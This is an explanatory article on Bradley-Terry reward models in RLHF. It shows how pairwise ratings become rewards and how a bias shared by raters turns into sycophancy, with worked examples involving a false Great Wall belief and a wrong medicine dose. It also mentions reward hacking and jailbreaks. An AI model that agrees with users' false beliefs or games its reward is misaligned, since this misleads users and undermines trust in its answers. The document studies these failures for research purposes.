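# Bradley-Terry reward models: why pairwise ratings can reward pleasing answers over correct ones

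## How pairwise ratings are turned into a reward

Many chat assistants are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of a model's output. RLHF relies on a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Developers train this network on a large set of choices people made between two answers to the same prompt. They then train the language model to give answers that earn high rewards. To turn choices into rewards, they usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the difference between two answers' rewards determines the odds that a person will choose one over the other.

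The reward is therefore a prediction of which answer people will choose. People often choose the correct answer, but they also respond to agreement, confidence, length and polish. A network fitted to their choices will tend to reward any feature that helps predict those choices, whether or not the answer is correct.

### From a prompt to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, because a model trained only on large amounts of text has learnt to continue text rather than answer questions. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name and then rambles about executive orders and gambling law. Next, developers collect people's choices and fit the reward model to them. Finally,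 they sample answers from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose a user writes to a language model, "I read that you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. What else can you see from up there?" The model produces two answers. Answer A corrects the belief about the wall and then describes what an astronaut would see. Answer B accepts the belief and adds a few more landmarks. A rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user, picks one. This produces a pairwise comparison, a record of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The record doesn't include the rater's reasons or whether the chosen answer was true.

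In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The base policy is the language model before the final step. Developers now combine RLHF with other methods in this later training, including reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, though Lambert still describes RLHF as the dominant method for tuning a model to people's preferences.

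### Why raters compare instead of grading

When people mark answers out of 100, some are generous and others harsh, and the same rater's standard can drift over time. Asking raters to choose between two answers side by side removes much of this inconsistency, but it collects less information. Each choice carries one bit, while a mark could carry much more, and sorting marks also produces comparisons.

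Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the idea on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 people and randomly assigned each person either to enter numbers or to pick the larger of two items. They then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could measure both groups' errors in the same way. People who estimated how much of a box a circle filled got 18% of the orderings wrong when they entered numbers and 6% when they compared directly. For distances between cities, the error rates were 46% and 17%. Comparing was also faster on all seven tasks, sometimes by a lot. The median time for a spelling task was 144 seconds for comparing and 525 seconds for entering numbers.

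In the two tasks that look most like judging a chatbot's answers, people rated taglines for a product and the relevance of images to a search query. Neither task had a right answer, so here Shah and colleagues measured error by how often people disagreed with each other. Comparison again had less error, but by a smaller margin (29% against 31% for taglines, and 22% against 27% for images). The experiment suggests that comparisons are quicker and a little more consistent for this sort of material, but it doesn't show that the raters were right.

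In the paper's theoretical analysis, the error of both methods shrinks at the same rate as judgements accumulate. Comparisons are therefore the better choice only if they are less noisy by enough to make up for providing less information.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its origins

Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

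The logistic function σ turns any gap between A's reward and B's into the probability of choosing A over B. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap equals the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B. Many older texts give each item a positive "worth", equal to exp(r), and write the same probability as A's worth divided by the sum of the two worths.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley traced his interest to sensory testing, in which people judge taste, smell or colour. These have no natural measuring scale, and tasters tire if they face many samples at once. In one of Bradley and Terry's early examples, two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three different diets. The judges disagreed sharply about the first diet, which won one of its ten comparisons with one judge and seven of ten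 with the other. The pooled scores showed no clear difference between diets, an early case of the single-score assumption failing. Bradley also credited Ernst Zermelo with proposing the same model in the 1920s, to rate chess players.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a closely related model in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He supposed that a specimen of handwriting seems better to an observer on some occasions than on others, and that the observer prefers whichever of two specimens seems better at that moment. These impressions follow a normal distribution on his scale, and in the simplest version, Case V, every specimen has the same spread. Replacing the normal curve with the very similar logistic one gives the Bradley-Terry model. Bradley compared the choice between the two models to the choice between logit and probit, two standard ways of modelling yes-or-no outcomes,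 and reported that they give very similar results in applications. Thurstone thought it safe to pool the judgments of a group as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" for or against parts of the specimen.

An experimenter can count correct judgements when people compare two weights, because one really is heavier, but not when they compare handwriting. Thurstone wrote in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that the proportions in his law "are merely proportions of similar judgments". The same is true of the proportions behind scores fitted to raters' choices between chatbot answers, including choices about factual questions, like the one about the Great Wall, where nobody looked up the answer.

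### Deriving the formula from noisy impressions

Thurstone's idea, now called random utility, leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose a rater's impression of each answer is its score plus a random error, and the rater chooses the answer that makes the stronger impression. Let the errors be independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The probability that a standard Gumbel error falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

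Write a for exp(r(A)) and b for exp(r(B)). The impression of B falls below some level x with probability exp(−b·exp(−x)). The impression of A has density a·exp(−x)·exp(−a·exp(−x)) at that level. Raters choose A whenever B's impression falls below A's, so the probability of that choice is the product of these two expressions, summed over every x. Substituting t = exp(−x) simplifies the sum to

P(A chosen over B) = ∫₀^∞ a·exp(−(a + b)t) dt = a / (a + b).

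Dividing the numerator and denominator by a gives σ(r(A) − r(B)). σ arises here because the difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows the logistic distribution, which has σ as its cumulative distribution function.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) credits Thompson and Singh (1967) with an argument for why impressions might follow a Gumbel distribution. In this argument, an impression results from many small stimuli. If the rater averages them, the impression is roughly normally distributed, which gives Thurstone's model. If the strongest stimulus determines the impression, then for many common distributions of stimuli the impression follows a Gumbel distribution, which gives Bradley-Terry. The argument provides little reason to think that raters of chatbot answers form impressions this way. Hamilton and colleagues collect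 about two dozen other ways to derive the formula, several of which require no assumptions about psychology.

For preference data, the randomness may instead come from which rater happens to get the pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) treats each rater as perfectly consistent but with personal biases for or against each answer. The Bradley-Terry formula then holds if the difference between a rater's biases on the two answers follows the same logistic distribution across raters for every prompt and every pair of answers. On this reading, a preference that all raters share is part of r rather than noise, so if nearly everyone likes to hear that they are right, r includes that preference.

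### Fitting the scores

To fit the scores, developers give each comparison the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had assigned to the choice the rater actually made. The loss is 0.69 when the two answers have equal scores. It falls to 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3 and rises to 3.05 when it trails by 3.

Training uses gradient steps, which are small changes to the network's parameters that lower the loss. Each step pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, and the strength of the push equals the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. If the model had given the rater's choice a probability of 95%, the push is 0.05 and little changes. If it had given 5%, the push is 0.95, nineteen times larger.

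Suppose 100 raters compare A with B and 73 choose A. During fitting, each of those 73 choices widens the gap between the two scores in proportion to 1 − σ, where σ is the model's predicted probability that A wins, and each of the other 27 narrows it in proportion to σ. These effects cancel when 73(1 − σ) = 27σ, which gives σ = 0.73 and a gap of ln(73/27), or about 1.0. If B beats a third answer, C, by the same margin, the gaps add up to about 2.0, and the model predicts that A would beat C 88% of the time, even though nobody has compared the two. Multiplying the odds gives the same result, since 2.7 to 1 twice over is 7.3 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues, following Good (1955), show that the whole Bradley-Terry model can be derived from this rule of multiplying odds along a chain. Thurstone's version predicts 89% from the same data.

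Bradley worked through a real case of this kind, a taste test in which people compared four versions of a product in five of the six possible pairs. The two versions that nobody compared with each other had fitted worths of 0.229 and 0.143, which implies that the first would win 62% of the time.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to the scores of A, B and C changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary and a reward of 4.2 means nothing by itself. Raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, so a different constant could be added to the scores for each prompt without changing the predictions for these comparisons. A higher reward on one question than on another therefore need not reflect a better answer. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to keep comparisons within a prompt and argue for mixing prompts, partly because answers to different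 prompts tend to differ more in score and are easier to tell apart.

### When almost every answer appears only once

In the examples so far, each item has its own score, estimated from many comparisons. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of competing language models, also works this way. Sun and colleagues cite 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons there, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward model data, by contrast, almost every answer appears in exactly one comparison. N answers therefore come with N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N, even in theory.

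Fitting a separate score to each answer would fail here for two reasons. First, no chain of comparisons would link one pair to another, and Bradley's method requires such links. Second, one rater chose A over B once, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite.

Statisticians met a version of this problem long ago, when they wanted to rate a team before it had played. In 1973 A. Springall made the score depend on measurable features of the item. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* sets it out, the logarithm of the worth becomes a weighted sum of the features:

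r(answer) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The unknowns are now the weights, and every comparison in the dataset helps estimate the same weights. A new item's score can then be computed from its features and these weights.

A reward model is this regression with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. In the usual design, as Lambert describes it, developers take a language model and add a small layer that reads its internal state at the end of the answer and returns one number. They train it on the loss above, commonly with a single pass through the data so that the network does not memorise individual pairs. Pooling across comparisons matters because each one is a weak signal. Sun and colleagues work out one simple case, with normally distributed scores and moderately noisy raters, in which only about 67.5% of choices go to the answer with the higher underlying score. They also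 prove, under smoothness conditions, that with enough comparisons the fitted reward gaps converge to the gaps between the scores that drive raters' choices, but this does not guarantee that correct answers get higher rewards.

Suppose the shared weights add 1.0 to the reward for a correct answer and 1.5 for an answer that agrees with the user, with everything else equal. When the user holds a false belief, an answer can be correct or agree with the user, but not both, and the agreeing answer wins with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. The network may have learned those weights from conversations about films and recipes, but it would still apply them to a question about drug doses that no rater ever saw. A real network uses patterns in the text rather than a feature labeled "correct", and agreement and tone are probably easier to detect in text than truth is.

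### Sycophancy and assertiveness

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when it is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) measures this using prompts that convey a false belief, either outright ("I believe climate change is a hoax") or through the framing of a question. Each answer gets a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly it endorses that belief, and a policy's sycophancy is the average of this value over the prompts and the policy's answers. Some writers also use the word for flattery or for emotional validation without a factual mistake. The narrower definition has the advantage that a sycophantic answer is always wrong. It excludes mistakes that a model would make without any hint of what the user thinks.

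Assertiveness is how confidently an answer is worded, regardless of whether it is correct. "The treaty dates from 1648" is more assertive than "I think the treaty dates from 1648, but check", even if the right year is 1658. An assertive answer can flatly contradict the user, so it need not be sycophantic. A rater who cannot check the facts can still see whether an answer agrees with the user and how confident it sounds.

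### Putting the reward to use

Once the reward model exists, developers can train the language model against it. Simply maximising the reward would be risky, because the reward only stands in for what they want, and a model that pursues it without limit may drift into strange text that happens to score well. The standard objective therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the base policy. For each prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

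average reward under π − β⁻¹ × KL(π ‖ π_base).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average of log(π / π_base) over answers drawn from π, and it equals zero only when the two policies are identical. The number β sets the optimisation pressure, so a larger β lets the model move further from its starting point to increase the reward.

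This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira and colleagues use as their starting point:

π*(answer) = π_base(answer) × exp(β × r(answer)) / Z.

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this line for r and substituting the result into the objective gives a constant minus β⁻¹ times the KL divergence between π and π*. This expression is largest when π equals π*, which confirms the solution. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the base policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The constant that the comparisons left undetermined does not affect the optimal policy, because adding it to the reward of every answer to a prompt multiplies both Z and the exponential factor by the same amount, which cancels. Practical training algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) only approximate this solution.

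Answers A and B have a fitted gap of about 1.0. If the base policy gives each of them half the time, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives A 73% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred A. At β = 3 it gives A 95% of the time. This is one way that optimisation can enlarge a bias among raters.

Best-of-N uses the reward without any further training. The developer draws N answers from the base policy, scores them all, and shows the user the one with the highest reward. A larger N applies more optimisation pressure. With N = 16, the answer shown comes from the top tenth of the base policy's answers, as ranked by the reward, 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶), compared with 10% for a single draw. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards, not the size of the gaps between them, so any method that ranks the answers in the same order would work equally well. This is part of why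 Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry loss is convenient but not necessary.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model but keeps the assumption. It runs the exact solution backwards. If the trained policy is optimal for some reward, then that reward must equal β⁻¹ × log(π / π_base) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula only involves differences, so the shared term drops out, and the loss for a comparison becomes

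−log σ( β⁻¹ log[π(chosen) / π_base(chosen)] − β⁻¹ log[π(rejected) / π_base(rejected)] ).

(Papers on DPO usually write β for the quantity that appears here as β⁻¹.) Developers can minimise this loss directly on the language model, using the same records of raters' choices. Doing so raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the base policy, so anything that sways raters still influences the model. Developers then have no separate scorer, and Sun and colleagues consider best-of-N and similar selection difficult or impossible without one.

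## What the Bradley-Terry assumption leaves out

Critics of the Bradley-Terry model often conflate three problems. The formula may fit people's choices badly. Raters may differ from one another, so that one score has to represent many opinions. Or raters may share a bias towards the same wrong answer. A better formula can fix a bad fit. It can help with differing raters up to a point, but comparisons don't record how much each rater cares. It can't remove a shared bias, because fitting the choices more closely also means fitting the bias more closely.

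### When the formula fits the choices badly

Ratings of a single pair of answers can't contradict the Bradley-Terry model. Unless every rater chooses the same answer, some reward gap reproduces the split exactly. A bad fit shows up only with three or more answers.

The weakest requirement is that majority preferences don't form a cycle. If most raters choose A over B and most choose B over C, then most should choose A over C. Scores always put the answers in one order, so no set of scores can reproduce a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes cycles to different features deciding different comparisons. Raters might pick A over B for its accuracy, B over C for its friendliness, and C over A because A is too long. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) points out that a group can also produce a cycle when every member is consistent. If one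 rater ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and another C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

Giving each answer a single score requires more than majorities that form a consistent order. The chance that raters choose one answer over another must depend only on the gap between the two scores, and a larger gap must mean a more lopsided choice. Suppose 51% of raters choose A over B, 90% choose B over C, and 60% choose A over C. The majorities rank A first, B second, and C third. But if A scores higher than B, at least 90% of raters should choose A over C, and only 60% do. This violates a rule psychologists call strong stochastic transitivity. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B above A by 0.41 and predict that 60% of raters will choose B over A, when only 49% do. Collecting more comparisons would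 not correct this error.

The logistic curve adds the strictest requirement, which is that odds multiply along a chain. If raters prefer answer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they preferred A to C only 80% of the time, a differently shaped curve could still fit the ratings with one score per answer, but the logistic curve could not.

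Outside chatbot research, people rarely produce cycles but often break the stricter rule, strong transitivity. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review by Rieskamp and colleagues, who found little evidence of cycles but many violations of strong transitivity. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* also describes cycles as relatively scarce. In one experiment in *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students compared their own motives in pairs. About 60% of them had no violations and the average rate was 4%, though one student reached 55%. *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models* says the Bradley-Terry assumptions are especially likely to fail when options differ on several dimensions, as chatbot answers do. Ordinary reward-model data can't show how often cycles occur, because an answer that appears in only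 one comparison can't be part of a cycle.

Developers also use language models as raters, and the evidence there is more direct. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of strong transitivity in every combination of model and dataset it tested, after controlling for the order and labelling of the options. In dilemmas about whom to sacrifice, gpt-oss-20b picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured picking the old woman over the athlete.

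Munos and colleagues handle cycles by not giving each answer its own score. Their network takes both answers as input and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. With no score to maximise, they look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, called a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, that policy plays each move a third of the time.

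In a version of their example, 30% of raters always choose answer 2 over answer 1, 35% always choose answer 1 over answer 3, and 35% always choose answer 3 over answer 2. Each rater chooses at random on the other two pairs. A Bradley-Terry reward model scores answer 1 slightly higher than the others, so a policy that maximises this reward gives answer 1 every time. The Nash policy gives answer 1 with probability 35%, answer 2 with probability 35%, and answer 3 with probability 30%.

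A model that takes answers in pairs needs a lot of computation, since 100 answers make 4,950 pairs. The general preference model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) processes each answer once and gives it a vector instead of a number. In the simplest case, every answer is a point on a circle, and the log-odds of choosing one over another equal the sine of the angle between them, measured in a fixed direction. Three answers spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which the vectors' endpoints lie on a straight line. Zhang and colleagues assembled a set of cyclic preferences to test the model, which was almost perfectly accurate on them, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing.

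When raters unanimously prefer one answer in a pair, the Bradley-Terry model fits their choices best with an infinite gap between the two answers' rewards. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimal policy then never gives the losing answer, however strong the penalty for departing from the base policy. The unanimity may be due to chance. If 80% of people prefer A, three raters will all choose it about half the time, and a pair with only one label is always unanimous. DPO is more prone to this problem than standard RLHF, because in practice RLHF's separate reward model tends to underfit the data, which keeps the gaps finite.

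Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the log-odds with the probability itself. IPO maximises the chance that raters choose an answer over one drawn from the policy that produced the data. Because this chance cannot exceed 1, the penalty still constrains the policy when raters all agree. If the base policy gives A and B equally often and every rater picks A, the IPO policy at β = 1 gives A 62% of the time.

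Sun and colleagues still score each answer but fit the scores differently. They split each comparison into a winner and a loser, then train an ordinary classifier to predict whether an individual answer won or lost. The classifier's scores need not equal Bradley-Terry rewards as long as they rank the answers correctly, a property Sun and colleagues call order consistency.

### When raters differ from one another

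Suppose a user asks about the dose of a medicine, and one of two answers is wrong but a little friendlier. Nine raters in ten miss the error and slightly prefer the wrong answer, so its utility (how good a rater judges it to be) is 1 point higher for them than the other answer's. One rater in ten is a pharmacist who sees a grave error, and for that rater the wrong answer's utility is 20 points lower. The average gap is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so the wrong answer is worse on average.

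If each rater chooses by the logistic formula with their own gap, the first group picks the wrong answer 73% of the time and the pharmacists almost never do. The wrong answer therefore wins 0.9 × 0.73, or about 66%, of comparisons, and the fitted reward puts it ahead by ln(0.658/0.342), or about 0.65. The most a pharmacist can do is vote against the wrong answer every time. If the pharmacists had put the gap at −8, the win rate would change by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but the average gap would be +0.1, making the wrong answer better on average. No formula can distinguish these two populations using a realistic number of choices.

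*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared and that each answer can take any score.

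This is because, as in the 73-to-27 example, the best fit predicts as many wins for each answer as it actually had. A higher score means more predicted wins against the same rivals, so the answers with higher scores are those that won more often.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that Borda count ignores how strongly raters feel. It uses only an answer's position in each rater's ranking, so a disastrous answer and a merely bad one can both count as last. In their example, most users of a college admissions chatbot come from well-off families and would slightly rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the few who badly need that information lose it. The same insensitivity can protect against a small group with extreme views, and Siththaranjan and colleagues say that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

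Borda count also makes the ranking of two answers depend on which others are in the pool. In the 51-90-60 example, B ranks above A only because B beats C so heavily. Without C, A comes first. Every voting rule has some defect of this sort. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) cites Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about rules that combine individual rankings into one. With three or more options, no such rule can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences and rank each pair without regard to the other options, unless it copies one person's ranking.

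If raters gave numerical scores instead, a regression on everyone's utilities would in principle converge to the average. But raters use scales differently. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) describe one rater who marks between 0 and 10 and another who marks between 90 and 100, so whose opinion counts for more depends only on the scale each one uses. Averages are reliable only if raters agree on the best and worst possible answers and give them the same marks. That may hold for translation, but not for open-ended conversation.

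Siththaranjan and colleagues instead use the same comparisons to fit a spread of scores to each answer. A wide spread marks an answer that raters disagree about. They tested the idea on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They did not label which pairs were which when training the model. They then tested it on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of these prompts. Ranking answers by the bottom 1% of their fitted spread cut this to 13%, while accuracy in predicting raters' helpfulness choices fell from 68% to 66%. A developer could rank answers to the medicine question the same way, provided the fitted spread reflects the pharmacists' objections.

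Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, consider two rules that a fair combination of opinions should obey. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater ranks A above B, A gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices form a ranking that the reward can express, the reward reproduces it. They prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, Bradley-Terry and nearly every other convex loss break both rules. Bradley-Terry satisfies Pareto optimality when each answer can take any score, so its Pareto failure comes from restricting the reward to a weighted sum.

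Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that a reward fitted to raters' choices can score an answer below one that every rater considers worse. Their example has only four answers and two features. Two raters care only about the first feature and a third cares only about the second. One answer is slightly better than another on both features, so all three raters prefer it. Among the remaining answers, those with more of the first feature have less of the second, by a larger margin. A reward that falls as either feature rises fits the majority's choices among these answers, but it gives the answer that everyone preferred a lower score than the one that is worse on both features.

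Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network. Their proofs assume fixed features, but developers usually retrain the whole network, which can change its features to fit the choices. The proofs therefore show that the failure is possible, but not how often it occurs in large reward models.

To fix these failures, Ge and colleagues designed a voting rule that satisfies both axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that violates them less often than Bradley-Terry. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss but change the data. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this recovers Pareto optimality in an idealised case where the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly.

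### When raters share a bias

In the Great Wall example, one answer corrects the user's false belief and the other agrees with it. Suppose 70% of raters can't check the facts and choose the wrong answer 75% of the time, while the other 30% can check and choose it 5% of the time. The wrong answer then wins 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 54% of comparisons, and its fitted reward is higher than the correct answer's by ln(0.54/0.46), or about 0.16.

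The formula fits this pair perfectly, so more labels only make the estimate of the 0.16 gap more precise. With 100 labels, the standard error of the gap is about 0.20, and the correct answer would win a majority about 18% of the time. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is 0.02, and the correct answer would almost never win. Pooling many judgements brings a group closer to the truth when each member is more likely to be right than wrong, but here a rater picked at random is right 46% of the time.

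Nobody can recover correctness from these choices alone, because a shared bias affects them in the same way as a difference in quality. Sun and colleagues' version of the model centres raters' personal biases on zero. Suppose instead that raters share a bias towards the more agreeable answer, so the centre is m. If that answer's true quality exceeds the other's by d, the probability of choosing it is σ(d + m). The choices can therefore be used to estimate only the sum d + m. If the sum is 0.16, the agreeable answer could be better by 0.16 with no rater bias, or worse by 1 with a bias of 1.16 towards it. Both explanations predict the same choices for any number of raters, so any method that uses only the choices must return the same reward in both cases.

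Knowing who made each choice would not be enough either. A developer could find a larger group that picks the agreeable answer 75% of the time and a smaller group that picks it 5% of the time. The smaller group may have checked the facts, or it may dislike a friendly tone and the larger group may be right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related result, that even unlimited comparisons cannot always identify the answer with the highest average utility when hidden context affects choices. To identify the correct answer, the developer needs information from outside the choices, such as a known answer, a source, or independent evidence about which raters can check the facts. Models that estimate each rater's reliability also need such information.

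A choice also doesn't record the rater's reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write a critique of two answers before picking one. In 26% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the same answer as the human raters but gave a critique that didn't match theirs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in 34% of cases. Such mismatches were very rare on mathematics problems, where guessing the result is much harder.

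The table shows the results of applying the alternatives to Bradley-Terry to the 54% pair. It assumes that the base policy gives the two answers equally often and that every method has the same optimisation pressure, β = 10. The objective multiplies the KL penalty by 1/β, so the penalty's weight is 0.1. Each method expresses the wrong answer's lead in its own units.

| Method | Lead of the wrong answer | Wrong answers after training |
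|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward, or DPO | 0.16 | 83% |
| General preference model | 0.16 | 83% |
| Classifier of winners and losers | 0.32 | 96% |
| IPO | 0.04 | 60% |
| Nash learning | 0.04 | 60% |

All five methods make the wrong answer more common than the 50% it started with. IPO and Nash learning increase its share less because they work with probabilities, which differ less than log-odds. Cutting the weight of their KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.025 would bring them up to the Bradley-Terry reward's 83%. Without the penalty, all five would give the wrong answer every time. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains language models with a general preference model and adds a separate monitor against reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards by exploiting flaws in the reward.

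Fitting a spread of scores would show that raters disagree about this pair, but not which answer is correct, because the disagreement gives no reason to trust the 30%. If all raters had the same bias, there would be no disagreement to find.

The axioms of Ge and colleagues would require the reward model to have this bias. Majority consistency requires it to rank the answer that 54% of raters prefer first, and if every rater preferred that answer, Pareto optimality would too. Ge and colleagues propose the axioms for questions on which people's values legitimately differ, which they contrast with problems in which people give noisy estimates of a single truth. Many questions put to a chatbot are factual, and for those an accurate count of votes can still favor the wrong answer. Hollender and Kraiczy avoid some of this by treating written principles, such as honesty, as the voters. That helps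 with correctness only if whoever applies the principle can tell which answer is true.

### Bradley-Terry as a usable approximation

Since no rival formula removes a shared bias, the choice between formulas depends on fit, compute and convenience, and these give good reasons to choose Bradley-Terry. Cycles appear to be uncommon in people's choices, and a reward model needs to process each answer only once. Errors in the size of the gaps between scores don't change which answer best-of-N selects, as long as the order is right.

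Differences between raters are not always a problem either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks answers by average utility when raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, provided that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting these conditions. The medicine question doesn't meet them, because the pharmacists object strongly to only one of the two answers.

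Benchmark results give no clear reason to abandon Bradley-Terry. Zhang and colleagues report that their general preference model consistently beats it on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. But *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) leaves RewardBench out of one of its averages because test material is known to have leaked into training data. On the three remaining benchmarks, a Bradley-Terry model from DeepSeek with 27 billion parameters averaged 64.3. A model of the same size that reads both answers together averaged 62.9, and one that writes a critique first averaged 64.5. The paper's own model, which predicts a distribution over ratings and includes Bradley-Terry as a special case, averaged 68.5 with 32 billion parameters. Adding labels for whether each answer was good, normal or bad raised that only to 68.9. Part of the model's lead over the DeepSeek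 models could come from different base models and training data.

Developers can also keep the formula and add other training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one network on both ordinary comparisons and separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They then optimised a small language model against it, using prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data. The small model's answers kept improving according to a larger reward model, while several rival methods stalled or got worse. The Bradley-Terry loss was unchanged, so the extra ratings probably explain the gain. But the larger reward model had also learned from preference data, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the answers became more correct or only more appealing to raters.

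## How optimisation enlarges a small bias in the ratings

When raters choose the wrong answer about the Great Wall in 54% of comparisons, the wrong answer's fitted reward is only 0.16 higher than the correct answer's. Training can still make the wrong answer much more common, because the optimal policy weights each answer by the exponential of β times its reward.

Suppose the base policy agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the other 80%. Every agreeing answer has a reward of 0.16, and every correcting answer has a reward of 0. Training multiplies the odds of agreement, which start at 1 to 4, by exp(0.16β). The share of agreeing answers rises to 23% at β = 1, 55% at β = 10 and 86% at β = 20. Best-of-8 sampling raises it to 83%. The user sees a correction only when all eight draws are corrections, which has a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

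### What determines the change

Shapira and colleagues, who presented their analysis at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, derived a formula for how optimisation changes any measurable behaviour. Let g be a number that describes an answer, such as 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Write E for an average over the base policy's answers to one prompt. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(βr) / Z, where Z = E[exp(βr)], so the average of g after training is E[g·exp(βr)] / Z. Subtracting the average before training gives

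change in g = (E[g·exp(βr)] − E[g]·E[exp(βr)]) / Z = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z.

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with a higher g tend to have a higher exp(βr). Z is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. The right-hand side depends only on the reward and the base policy, so a developer can estimate the change from samples before training starts.

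For a yes-or-no behaviour, the formula becomes simpler. Let p be the share of the base policy's answers that agree with the user, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(βr) among agreeing and correcting answers. Then

change in the share of agreeing answers = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

In the example at β = 10, m₁ is 4.95, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.79. The change is 0.2 × 0.8 × 3.95 / 1.79 = 0.35, so the share rises from 20% to 55%.

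When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately β × p(1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers). So weak optimisation pressure increases sycophancy on a prompt if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. At β = 1 this approximation matches the exact 23%, but at β = 10 it gives only 46%.

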